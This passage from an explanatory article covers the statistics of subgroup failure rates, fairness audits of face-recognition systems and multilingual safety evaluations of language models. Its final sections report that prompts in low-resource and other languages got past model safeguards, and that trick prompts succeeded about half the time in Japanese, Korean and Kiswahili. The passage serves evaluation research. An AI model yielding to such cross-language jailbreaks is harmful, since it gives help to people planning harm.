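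But a model has to match real bodies before anyone can rely on it, and modellers lack data on largely the same bodies that dummy designers did. NHTSA has helped develop a model of an average woman but hasn't finished validating it. The agency is still collecting cadaver data on average-sized women, women aged 70 or over and obese women. An engineer can set a model's age to 80 in a few seconds, but without measurements from old people's ribs the result is an informed guess. If modellers fill the gap by scaling data from men, the simulation will rest on the same assumption as the Hybrid III.

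Official ratings have started to use simulated bodies in limited ways. For cars with hoods that pop up to cushion a pedestrian, Euro NCAP has makers run simulations with human body models of different heights to check that the hood rises in time. China's rating programme will add a virtual whiplash test in 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Virtual Testing Research on Rear Impact Occupant Protection* (2026). The test will use EvaRID, which is a simulated dummy of an average-sized woman, not a human body model. Its injury limits are 20% lower than the male dummy's, which makes some allowance for women's greater vulnerability. However, EvaRID will sit in the second row and the male dummy in the driver's seat, so the results won't show how well the driver's seat protects a woman.

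### Controlled crashes and real ones

Laboratory tests can isolate causes that crash records can't. In the Saab tests, only the dummy changed while the seat and impact stayed the same, so the difference in neck readings came from the dummy. The tests also suggested a mechanism, a restraint that pushes the head forward, which gives seat designers something to fix. Injury records had shown only that the seat helped men more. NHTSA is taking a similar approach to ankle injuries, using female dummies and cadavers to compare a foot on the brake with a foot on the accelerator.

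The same control makes the tests a poor guide to how many people get hurt. A neck reading twice as high doesn't mean twice as many injuries, and the number of injuries also depends on how many such seats are on the road, who sits in them and how often another car hits them from behind. A test with one dummy, belted correctly in the prescribed position, also leaves out most of the variation among real occupants. In a NHTSA review of deaths among belted people in recent frontal crashes, personal factors such as age, height, belt use and seat position played a part for 32% of the women and 18% of the men.

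## The mathematics of averages and small groups

How badly an average can mislead depends partly on arithmetic that is the same for cars and AI systems. The overall failure rate is the sum of the groups' failure rates, each multiplied by the group's share of the cases:

F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

where w is a group's share, f is its failure rate, and the shares add up to 1. In the records of early air bags, children accounted for 1.04% of the deaths in frontal crashes, and the bag caused 41.6% of those deaths. Multiplying the two gives 0.43 percentage points. Everyone else accounted for 98.96% of the deaths, and the bag caused 0.26% of theirs, which adds 0.26 points. The total is 0.69%.

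### How much failure an average can hide

Suppose a pass mark allows an overall failure rate of F. One group has share w and fails at rate f, and everyone else fails at rate r. The product passes as long as wf + (1 − w)r is no more than F, so the group's failure rate can be as high as

f = (F − (1 − w)r) / w

The group's failure rate is at most F/w, which it reaches when nobody outside the group fails, or 100% if F/w is more than 1. The table gives this maximum for groups of different sizes.

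| Group's share of cases | Pass mark 90% | Pass mark 95% | Pass mark 99% | Pass mark 99.9% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 50% | 25% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 100% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 2% |
| 2% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 5% |
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The more often everyone else fails, the less often a small group can fail before the overall pass rate drops below the pass mark. With a 99% pass mark and a 0.5% failure rate among everyone else, a group that makes up 2% of the total can fail at most 25.5% of the time.

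A tester could protect small groups by raising the overall pass mark. The mark would have to be 99.9% to guarantee a failure rate of no more than 5% for any group that makes up 2% of the total, and 99.995% for a group that makes up 0.1%. Measuring the group separately is usually much easier than building a product that meets such a mark.

The ceiling of F/w assumes that all the failures could fall in one group. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) presents a less pessimistic version. The tester picks the traits that matter, such as age and race, and a minimum share of the population. The method then estimates the highest average error in any group that those traits can describe and that has at least that share. Given a pass mark, it can also find the smallest share for which every such group would still pass. In data on doses of the blood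 thinner warfarin, errors varied much more across groups defined by both age and race than across groups defined by either alone.

Averages can also hide errors that go in opposite directions. If a model overestimates risk by 10 points for half of its patients and underestimates it by 10 points for the rest, its average prediction is exactly right even though it is wrong for both halves. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) makes this point about AI systems that simulate survey respondents, which can match a population's average answer while getting every subgroup wrong. Failure rates can't cancel out like this because they can't be negative.

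### How many cases a group needs

A group's true failure rate may be well above zero even if the tester sees no failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, assuming the cases are independent. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three, and it is accurate enough for most purposes when n is above 30. The exact formula, as *R-BED* (2026) sets out for AI evaluation, requires 29 clean cases to show a failure rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

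These are minimums because they allow no failures. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without a failure. Showing a rate below 1% takes 473 cases if the tester allows one failure and 628 if the tester allows two.

A random sample must be large to include enough cases from a small group. If the group makes up 2% of the population, the tester needs about 15,000 random cases to expect 300 from the group. A sample of that size will still contain fewer than 300 about half the time. To be 95% sure of getting at least 300, the tester needs about 16,400 cases.

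Measuring rare harms requires far more data. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this kind of calculation to driverless cars and concluded that test driving alone couldn't establish their safety before release. Human drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the report, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher.

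By the same rule, a single successful crash test would show only that a car fails less than 95% of the time. Crash tests are more informative than that because engineers also record how far each reading was below its limit, and because repeated impacts on the same dummy give similar readings. AI evaluators can also learn more from each case by recording how wrong an answer was. But a large margin for one body in one seat is still a single observation about the population.

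Many AI test cases are also less independent than they seem. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined tests that try to provoke harmful answers from AI models. A clean run on 520 prompts bounds the harm rate at 0.57%, and a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 still has a 59% chance of such a run. Test designers often write many prompts from one template, so a model that handles one of them safely will probably handle the others safely too. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by

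1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts are worth about 88 independent ones. The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test. If speakers of a dialect phrase their requests differently, a clean run on standard English doesn't limit the failure rate for them.

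Showing that two failure rates differ usually takes more cases than showing that one is low. Kaur calculated that a tester needs 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The same calculation applies to comparing two groups. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, found a similar problem when they used artificial patient data to test a method for auditing medical risk models. Across 15 traits, the number of significant results was only loosely related to the size of the gap in error rates (a rank correlation of 0.56) and more closely related to the gap divided by the smallest gap that the data could reliably reveal (0.78). Only patients who have the disease can reveal whether the model misses it, so the number of sick patients in a group matters, not its total size. If an audit finds no gap, there may be none, the audit may have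 looked at the wrong features, or the group may have been too small. Roy and colleagues point out that the printed result looks the same in all three cases.

Some groups are so small that no result could settle the question. Suppose a system rejects half of all applicants and a group has four members. Even rejecting all four would happen by chance one time in 16, which is too often to count as significant at the usual 5% level. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for groups of any size. For groups below it, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating the question as unresolved and looking for other evidence, such as which features the system uses and how they lead to its decisions. Air bag investigators similarly traced individual deaths to their cause before there were enough deaths for statistical analysis.

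### Sampling a small group on purpose

Testers can avoid collecting 15,000 random cases by oversampling, which means taking more cases from the small group than its share. Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests, 2,000 of them from the group. The tester randomly selects 300 of the group's requests and 700 of the other 98,000. The system fails on 60 of the 300 (20%) and 14 of the 700 (2%).

The raw failure rate of 7.4% (74 in 1,000) is far too high because the group makes up 30% of the sample but only 2% of requests. To correct it, the tester weights each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. A case from the group had a 15% chance, so it represents 6.67 requests, while any other case represents 140. The weighted number of failures is 60 × 6.67 + 14 × 140, or about 2,360 in 100,000 requests, an overall failure rate of 2.36%.

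Oversampling makes the overall figure slightly less precise. Its standard error, which measures how much the figure would vary from sample to sample, rises from 0.48 percentage points with 1,000 random cases to 0.52. But the tester has 300 cases from the group, compared with about 20 in a random sample.

The correction works only if the tester knows each case's chance of selection. Reviewers of an AI system already in use often see the conversations that users complained about, and nobody knows how likely other conversations were to reach them. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, simulated this with PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users had rated every AI response. They sampled the responses that users had rejected about twice as often as the others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. Collecting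 more ratings narrowed the 95% intervals without removing the bias, so the intervals contained the true average much less often than 95% of the time.

### The cost of looking at many groups

A tester who looks at enough groups will find some that seem to do badly by chance. At the usual 5% significance level, testing 20 groups with no real differences carries a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent.

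Crossing traits multiplies the number of groups. Five traits with four levels each, such as four age bands and four regions, give 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations, and the tester should expect about 51 false alarms among them. Even with equal numbers in each combination, testing 300 cases per combination would take 307,200 cases, and a sample of 10,000 would have fewer than ten per combination on average. A sixth trait with four levels would raise the number of combinations to 4,096. In one data set, *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) found that many groups defined by race and ten-year age band contained a single person.

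The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 groups, a result counts only if it would happen by chance less than 0.25% of the time. The same correction applies when a tester wants to show that every group is safe. To be 95% confident that all 20 groups have failure rates below 1%, the tester needs 597 cases without a failure from each group, instead of the 299 needed to test one group alone. With 1,024 groups, the tester needs 988 from each, or about a million in total.

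Bonferroni's correction prevents nearly all false alarms but misses many real problems. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. The tester ranks the groups from smallest to largest p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if no real difference existed. With 20 groups, the limit is 5% × 1/20 for the smallest p-value, 5% × 2/20 for the second smallest, and so on. The tester flags every group up to the last one whose p-value is within its limit. If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.012, and the rest are above 0.05, Bonferroni's correction flags one group and Benjamini–Hochberg flags three.

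*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to flag groups that an AI system treats badly. The procedure still misses real problems when data are scarce. In one simulation in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), a method that used it found only 47% of the groups whose errors exceeded the allowed level. In practice, small samples can be a bigger obstacle than the correction for multiple tests. In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025), a model for reading heart scans seemed to do better on white patients than on Black or Asian patients, but the differences weren't statistically significant even before any such correction.

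Missing a problem in a safety test may lead to deaths, whereas a false alarm usually leads only to another round of testing. It therefore makes sense to flag groups generously at first and then test the flagged ones on new cases. New cases are needed because the groups that look worst in the first round look that way partly because of bad luck. Suppose 50 groups of 30 cases each all have a true failure rate of 10%. The worst of them will typically show about seven failures, or 23%. Any measure based on the worst group, or on the gap between the best and worst, will exaggerate the problem in the same way. Dropping the smallest groups, as some analysts do in response, excludes the people who were already most likely to be missing from the test.

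### Borrowing strength from similar groups

Statisticians have long needed estimates for places where a national survey reached only a few people. Their solution, called small area estimation, is to combine each area's own result with what the other areas suggest it should be. Testers can do the same for groups:

estimate = γ × (the group's own result) + (1 − γ) × (the shared estimate)

γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

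Here d is the variance of the group's result due to its small sample, and σ² is the variance of the true differences between groups. The shared estimate may be the average of all groups or a prediction from their characteristics. A group with little data has a large d and a small γ, so the formula pulls its result strongly towards the shared estimate. Statisticians call this shrinkage or smoothing.

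Suppose the shared failure rate is 10% and groups typically differ from it by 5 percentage points, so the variance between groups, σ², is 25. In one group, a system fails 6 of 25 cases, or 24%. The sampling variance is about 73, so γ, the weight on the group's own rate, is 0.26 and the smoothed estimate is 13.6%. If the system had failed 96 of 400 cases, also 24%, γ would be 0.85 and the estimate 21.8%.

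Pooling estimates across groups usually reduces their total error, because an extreme result in a small sample is often partly luck. But too much pooling biases the estimates, and too little leaves them unstable (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026, *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*).

### A few human grades and many automatic ones

Human graders are expensive, so many developers have one AI system grade another's answers. The automatic grader may consistently overcount or undercount failures. A method called prediction-powered inference uses a small number of human grades to correct for this. Suppose an automatic grader marks 8% of a group's 10,000 conversations as failures. Humans grade 200 of the 10,000, chosen at random, and find that 12% are failures, while the automatic grader had marked 9% of the same 200. Its rate was three percentage points too low on this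 sample, so the corrected estimate for the group is 8% + 3%, or 11%.

If the automatic grades are poor, the correction can add more noise than it removes. A tuned version therefore multiplies the automatic grader's contribution by a factor that falls towards zero when the automatic grades don't predict the human grades.

Kawano and colleagues combined the two ideas in a method called prediction-powered smoothing. It first calculates the tuned estimate for each group, then shrinks that estimate towards a prediction based on the group's average automatic grade. In an extended version, each group's estimate draws more on groups in the same category than on other groups.

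The researchers tested the method where they already knew the right answers. In the first test, they estimated how accurately Microsoft's phi-4 model answered each of 34 types of question, using 9,324 questions from five benchmarks. They drew a 10% sample, about 27 questions per type, and repeated the exercise 100 times. In place of automatic grades, they used one of three predictors of whether phi-4 would be right: the results of an older mathematics model, the results of a small general model, or the share of earlier models that had answered the question correctly. The table shows the typical error in percentage points.

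| Method | Mathematics model | Small general model | Earlier models' success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampled answers only | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Untuned correction | 10.6 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| Tuned correction | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Tuned correction with smoothing | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| The same, borrowing more within each benchmark | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

Doubling the sample reduced the error to 5.6 points, and the full method with the best predictor was nearly as accurate. Smoothing towards a plain average of all question types only reduced the error from 8.2 to 8.0. Most of the full method's improvement came from better information about each type.

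The second test used 68,371 responses from PRISM, each rated by a user from 1 to 100. The responses fell into 63 groups, one for each combination of 21 AI models and three kinds of conversation. A small OpenAI model predicted all the ratings for about six dollars. Its predictions were mediocre for single ratings (a correlation of 0.40) but very good for group averages (0.93). Using 10% of the human ratings and nothing else, the researchers got a typical error of 2.5 points. Adding the automatic grades and smoothing reduced it to 1.9, and adding facts about each response reduced it to 1.5. One of those facts was whether the user had chosen the response over the alternatives, which is strongly related to the rating. Many services don't have this information, so 1.9 may be a better guide to the error they could expect.

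Both tests used real data, and the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time on average. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) reports larger gains from a related method for medical predictions. Adding unlabelled cases reduced the error of group estimates by a factor of 5.3 for sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age, compared with using labelled cases alone.

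### When smoothing hides the outlier

Smoothing makes it harder for a tester to find the one group that is unlike the others. In the earlier example, it turned 6 failures in 25 into an estimate of 13.6%. If the group's true failure rate is 24%, smoothing has hidden most of the problem. The risk is greatest for small groups, whose estimates change most, and for groups that differ from the rest in ways the shared prediction doesn't account for.

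In a well-known example from baseball, Bradley Efron and Carl Morris in 1977 took 18 players' batting averages (hits divided by attempts) after 45 attempts and shrank them towards the average of all 18. The shrunken figures predicted the rest of the season better overall. According to Swarthmore College's notes on the data, the selection was designed to include Roberto Clemente, a presumed outlier. Clemente had started at .400 and went on to hit .346. Shrinkage predicted about .29, which was roughly as far off as the raw figure, but too low instead of too high. A method that minimises average error treats those two mistakes as equal. In a safety test, underestimating a group's failure rate is worse than overestimating it, because the group goes unchecked instead of being checked unnecessarily.

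The errors that Kawano and colleagues report are also averages over groups, so a lower error doesn't show that the estimate improved for the most unusual group. Their method includes a way to choose among estimates using only the sample at hand, but this too measures overall error, which it estimated to within about 7% for the chosen estimate in the PRISM test.

When analysts smooth a small group's results towards those of other groups, the choice of groups can matter as much as the amount of smoothing. Early air bags tripled the risk of death for infants and reduced it for adults, so smoothing the infants' results towards those of all passengers would have made the bags look safer for infants than they were. Smoothing towards the results for children aged 1 to 5, who were also at higher risk, would have distorted the estimate much less. Testers can guard against such mistakes by keeping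 the raw counts beside the smoothed estimates and collecting more cases where the two differ widely.

### Why a gap is not always a defect

Measuring every group's failure rate exactly doesn't show why the rates differ. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, using causal diagrams, which map what influences what. They considered six ways in which groups can differ, and in all six, even the best possible model could score differently across groups.

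Suppose a model diagnoses a disease from a scan, and every scan is either clear or borderline. The best possible model gets 5% of clear scans wrong and 30% of borderline ones, whatever the patient's age. Among younger patients 80% of scans are clear, and among older patients 40% are. The weighted-average formula gives the error rates:

younger patients: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%

older patients: 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%

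The model is wrong twice as often for older patients, though nobody could build a better one from these scans. To check whether the mix of scans explains the gap, a tester can reweight the younger patients' results so that 40% of their scans are clear, the same share as for older patients. The younger patients' error rate then rises to 20%, which matches the older patients' rate. Researchers who compare women and men in similar crashes face the same confounding problem.

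A gap can be harmful even when it has been explained. In the example, older patients get twice as many wrong diagnoses, and a hospital might reasonably refuse to use the model for them. The explanation does affect the choice of remedy. More training on the same scans wouldn't help, so the remedy would be a sharper scan or a doctor's review of borderline cases.

Reweighting can also make a bad model look acceptable. Suppose a model gets 50% of borderline scans wrong when 30% is achievable. Its error rates are 14% for younger patients and 32% for older ones, and reweighting again makes the gap disappear. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish errors that a better model would avoid from those that no model could. A tester also needs to estimate the achievable error rate for each group, for example from the best result that any model or doctor has reached. *A comparison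 of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) notes that the group with the lowest score may simply have the hardest cases, which complicates the idea of a worst group.

Other gaps arise because the same measurement means different things for different people. The same chest compression is far more dangerous to a 65-year-old than to a 35-year-old, so the difference in risk remains even between people with the same compression. In such cases the model needs the person's group as an input, or another variable that captures the difference.

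Pfohl and colleagues looked for both patterns in US census data, grouping people by race and ethnicity. When a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, differences in their other recorded characteristics explained much of the gap in performance between groups. When it predicted whether people had public health insurance, those characteristics generally didn't explain the gap, and adding race and ethnicity to the model's inputs improved its predictions for nearly every group.

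### Why equal scores do not prove fairness

In the scan example, a developer could equalize the two groups' error rates at 20% by making the model worse for younger patients. No older patient would benefit, and younger patients would get twice as many wrong diagnoses as before.

Equality between groups on one measure can also prevent equality on another. If a disease is more common in one group, a model that predicts each person's risk as well as possible will give risk scores that mean the same thing in both groups, but it generally won't miss the same share of sick people in each or raise false alarms at the same rate. Testers have to choose which kind of equality matters for the decision at hand.

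The answers that a test treats as correct may also be unfair to some groups. Roy and colleagues describe a widely used American algorithm that predicted patients' health costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Hospitals and insurers had historically spent less on Black patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Testing the algorithm against the same cost records could not have revealed this, even with separate results for each group.

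Finally, the people in the test may not represent their group. If a hospital's records confirm a diagnosis only for patients who had a follow-up scan, and doctors order that scan for fewer patients in one group, the records may leave out many of that group's missed cases. Reweighting can correct the comparison only if the tester knows or assumes how patients came to be in the records. Pfohl and colleagues recommend stating such assumptions because the recorded data can't confirm them.

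## Tests of AI systems group by group

An auditor can give an AI system the same task for every group and choose how many cases each group gets. Researchers who study crash records can't do either, because they have to work with the crashes that happened. The best-known audit of this kind tested software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph of their face.

### A balanced set of faces

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested the programs that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ offered in April and May 2017. None of the companies' documentation reported accuracy on a standard test.

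The existing test sets contained few people with darker skin. In IJB-A, a US government set of 500 public figures, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and 4.4% were darker-skinned women. In the larger Adience set, 86.2% had lighter skin and 7.4% were darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and where skin colour tends to be near the light or dark end of the range. A dermatologist classified each face as one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, which doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. Buolamwini and Gebru merged the six types into two groups, lighter and darker, because a judgement from a photograph could easily be one type off. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set.

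| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the faces but accounted for 61 to 72% of the errors. If the test set had had IJB-A's mix of people, the same error rates for each group would have given an overall error rate of about 2.2% for Microsoft and 5.1% for IBM, less than half their rates on the balanced set.

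Breaking the results down by one trait at a time would also have hidden the worst result. Face++'s error rates by gender were 21.3% for women and 0.7% for men. Its error rates by skin tone were 16.5% for darker-skinned people and 4.7% for lighter-skinned people. Neither comparison shows that the program failed on a third of darker-skinned women but on fewer than 1% of darker-skinned men.

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so the photography could have caused the gap. To check, the researchers looked separately at the 437 South Africans, who included 91 lighter-skinned people and whose portraits had consistent lighting and poses. Microsoft's program classified every man and every lighter-skinned woman correctly but misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so the program's true error rate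 for them could be as high as 10.5%, which is still less than half the rate for darker-skinned women.

The audit is strong evidence of which group the programs failed, but it doesn't establish why. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training photographs. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) used a near copy of the test set to look for causes. According to *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020), Muthukumar experimented with an open-source program and concluded that skin type itself had a minimal effect. If that is right, better lighting would not fix the problem, but training on a wider range of faces might.

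*Actionable Auditing*, a follow-up study by Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, found similar disparities in Amazon's software, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*.

### Official tests of face recognition

Police forces and airlines mostly use face analysis for recognition, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests recognition algorithms that developers submit. An algorithm gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but more misses, where the algorithm fails to link two photographs of the same person. Most systems use one threshold for everyone because they have no way to adjust it to the person in the picture.

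The two kinds of error have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, misses depend heavily on how the photograph is taken. Dark skin may be poorly lit, for example, or the camera may be at the wrong height for a very tall or short person. False matches happen even with excellent photographs, because an algorithm may give two strangers from one group higher similarity scores than two strangers from another. This may be because the developer trained it on too few faces from the first group. Better photography can therefore reduce misses but will do little about unequal false matches.

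In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) reports false match rates for an algorithm from the company Innovatrics. NIST set the threshold to give about one false match in 33,000 comparisons overall. For pairs of men aged 20 to 35, the rate was one in 24,000 when both were born in Poland and one in 1,550, about 15 times as high, when both were born in Ghana.

The problem grows when an algorithm searches a database, because it compares each photograph with every face stored there. A false alarm occurs when a search for someone who isn't in the database returns a match. In another of Grother's examples, the threshold corresponded to a false alarm rate of one in 500 searches, but the rate for East Asian women was one in 16.

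Part of such a gap can come from how many people from each group are in the database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test with eight groups, made up of women and men born in four regions. In one result, the false alarm rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women. The database contained 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, so an East Asian woman's photograph had about 3.4 times as many chances to match a stranger from her own group, which explains only a small part of the difference. In another result, the rate was 19 times as high for West African women as for East European women. Group size can't explain that difference, because the database contained only 10,675 West African women.

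The gap isn't inherent in the technology. NIST's guide also shows a result, from the same photographs and unequal database, in which no group's false alarm rate was more than three times that of East European women.

Children's faces pose a different problem because they change quickly. Grother reports that when a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI searched for people ten years after their first photograph, it missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men who were first photographed as young teenagers. The algorithm was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60, and some competing algorithms did much better on the teenagers. Grother also quotes Apple's warning that Face ID, its system for unlocking phones, is more likely to produce false matches among children under 13.

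NIST also tests software that estimates a person's age from a photograph. Differences between groups are shrinking among the newest algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

### A police search tool at five thresholds

British police use Cognitec software to search about 19 million photographs of people in custody. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this software with 401 volunteers, all actors, extras or police cadets. The testers added photographs of the volunteers to about 180,000 real custody photographs, which were divided equally between women and men and between Asian, Black and white people.

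The testers first ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 searches (99.9%). Only three searches failed, so the success rate was nearly the same for every group.

They then ran 3,914 searches for volunteers whose photographs they had left out of the database, so any match was a false alarm. The table shows how the results changed with the threshold.

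| Threshold | Correct person found | False alarms, everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

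At a threshold of 0.80, the software found the right person 99% of the time and raised few false alarms overall, but nearly 10% of searches for Black women produced a false alarm. A threshold of 0.90 eliminated the false alarms, but the software then missed people in some groups more often than in others. It found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers, 91.3% of the white volunteers and 86.9% of the Black volunteers.

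The headline result in the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) is a match in "over 99% of searches" at the setting police use. That figure counts only searches for people in the database, so false alarms cannot lower it. The department said the group differences occurred "in a limited set of circumstances".

Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. Given the laboratory's margin of error, their true false alarm rate at 0.80 is probably between about 5% and 15%, and even the low end is far above the 0.1% for white women. The photographs were also fairly clear, whereas police often search with stills from security cameras, so the results can't be used to predict error rates in real investigations.

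The share of false matches from each group also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory calculated that at a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 37% of the top-ranked false matches if police searched equally often for each group, but 9% if searches followed the pattern of arrests, most of which are of white men. An auditor who counted only the people wrongly returned would find a much smaller problem in the second case, even though a search for a Black woman would be just as likely to produce a false match.

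Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs ordered a higher threshold after learning of the results in September 2024, then reversed the decision the following month after forces complained about losing leads. The share of searches that returned possible matches had fallen from 56% to 14%, though those percentages don't show how many of the lost matches were correct. Officers review every match, but human review doesn't catch every mistake. In the United States, at least nine wrongful arrests have involved mistaken face matches, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

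The British results are for old software. The police database uses version 5.5, the current version is 5.9, and the maker says later versions have greatly reduced the bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has also bought a replacement from Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on that replacement reports that the algorithm can search accurately at settings with no significant variation between groups. The same laboratory tested a program for scanning live video, and Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports that group differences were not statistically significant at two of three thresholds.

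These results are encouraging, but the groups' error rates were not always equal, even where the differences were not significant. In the Cognitec test at 0.85, Black women had a false alarm rate of 1.2% and white people had no false alarms, a difference the laboratory considered too small to be significant. Police run about 25,000 searches a month, so a gap of that size could affect many people.

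### Safety in less common languages

Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to refuse harmful requests, but safety research has concentrated on English. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, cites earlier findings that harmful requests could get past GPT-4's safeguards in low-resource languages, which are those with little training data.

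*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how government institutes from eight countries and the European Union tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The full set contained 699 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. People who knew each language judged whether an answer was acceptable, meaning relevant and not helpful to someone planning harm.

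On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. (The institutes did not reveal which model was which.) The share of acceptable answers was generally slightly lower in other languages than in English, but in every language it was within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Japanese and Mandarin also had lower shares than English, so the gap wasn't limited to languages with little training data.

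The models did much worse on some combinations of language and topic. When prompts tried to trick a model into breaking its rules, at least one of the two models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Results in Kiswahili differed between the models by as much as 31 percentage points, so one model's good result in a language is weak evidence about another's.

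On privacy, English had a lower rate of acceptable answers than the best other language, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. The institutes tested Cantonese on fewer topics and found that a prompt was as likely to get a worse answer in English as in Cantonese.

The exercise has several weaknesses. The institutes used results from a single run per language, and most languages had few reviewers. Almost all the prompts were translations, and some kept English names or references to Japanese celebrities. The Canadian institute first translated its Cantonese prompts by machine, which often produced Mandarin, so a native speaker had to edit them heavily. The prompts assumed life in Hong Kong, but the reviewers applied Canadian law, under which some requests meant to be harmful were harmless. Such differences between the tests can look like a safety gap between languages.

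### What causes the gap, and how models differ

A model might refuse fewer harmful requests in a language because it understands that language poorly. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tested this by measuring refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately. As training data became scarcer, models refused fewer harmful requests but continued to answer harmless ones. The researchers could also tell from a model's internal activity whether a request was harmful, even in some languages where the model rarely refused, although the signal was weaker in low-resource languages. This suggests that the models had learned to recognise harm in these languages but not to act on it, so developers may not have to teach them about harm again in every language.

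Larger models can have smaller gaps between groups. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) scored answers from two sizes of Meta's Llama model for correctness on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Language | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 4.48 | 4.80 |
| German | 3.58 | 4.62 |
| Average of low-resource languages | 2.67 | 4.01 |

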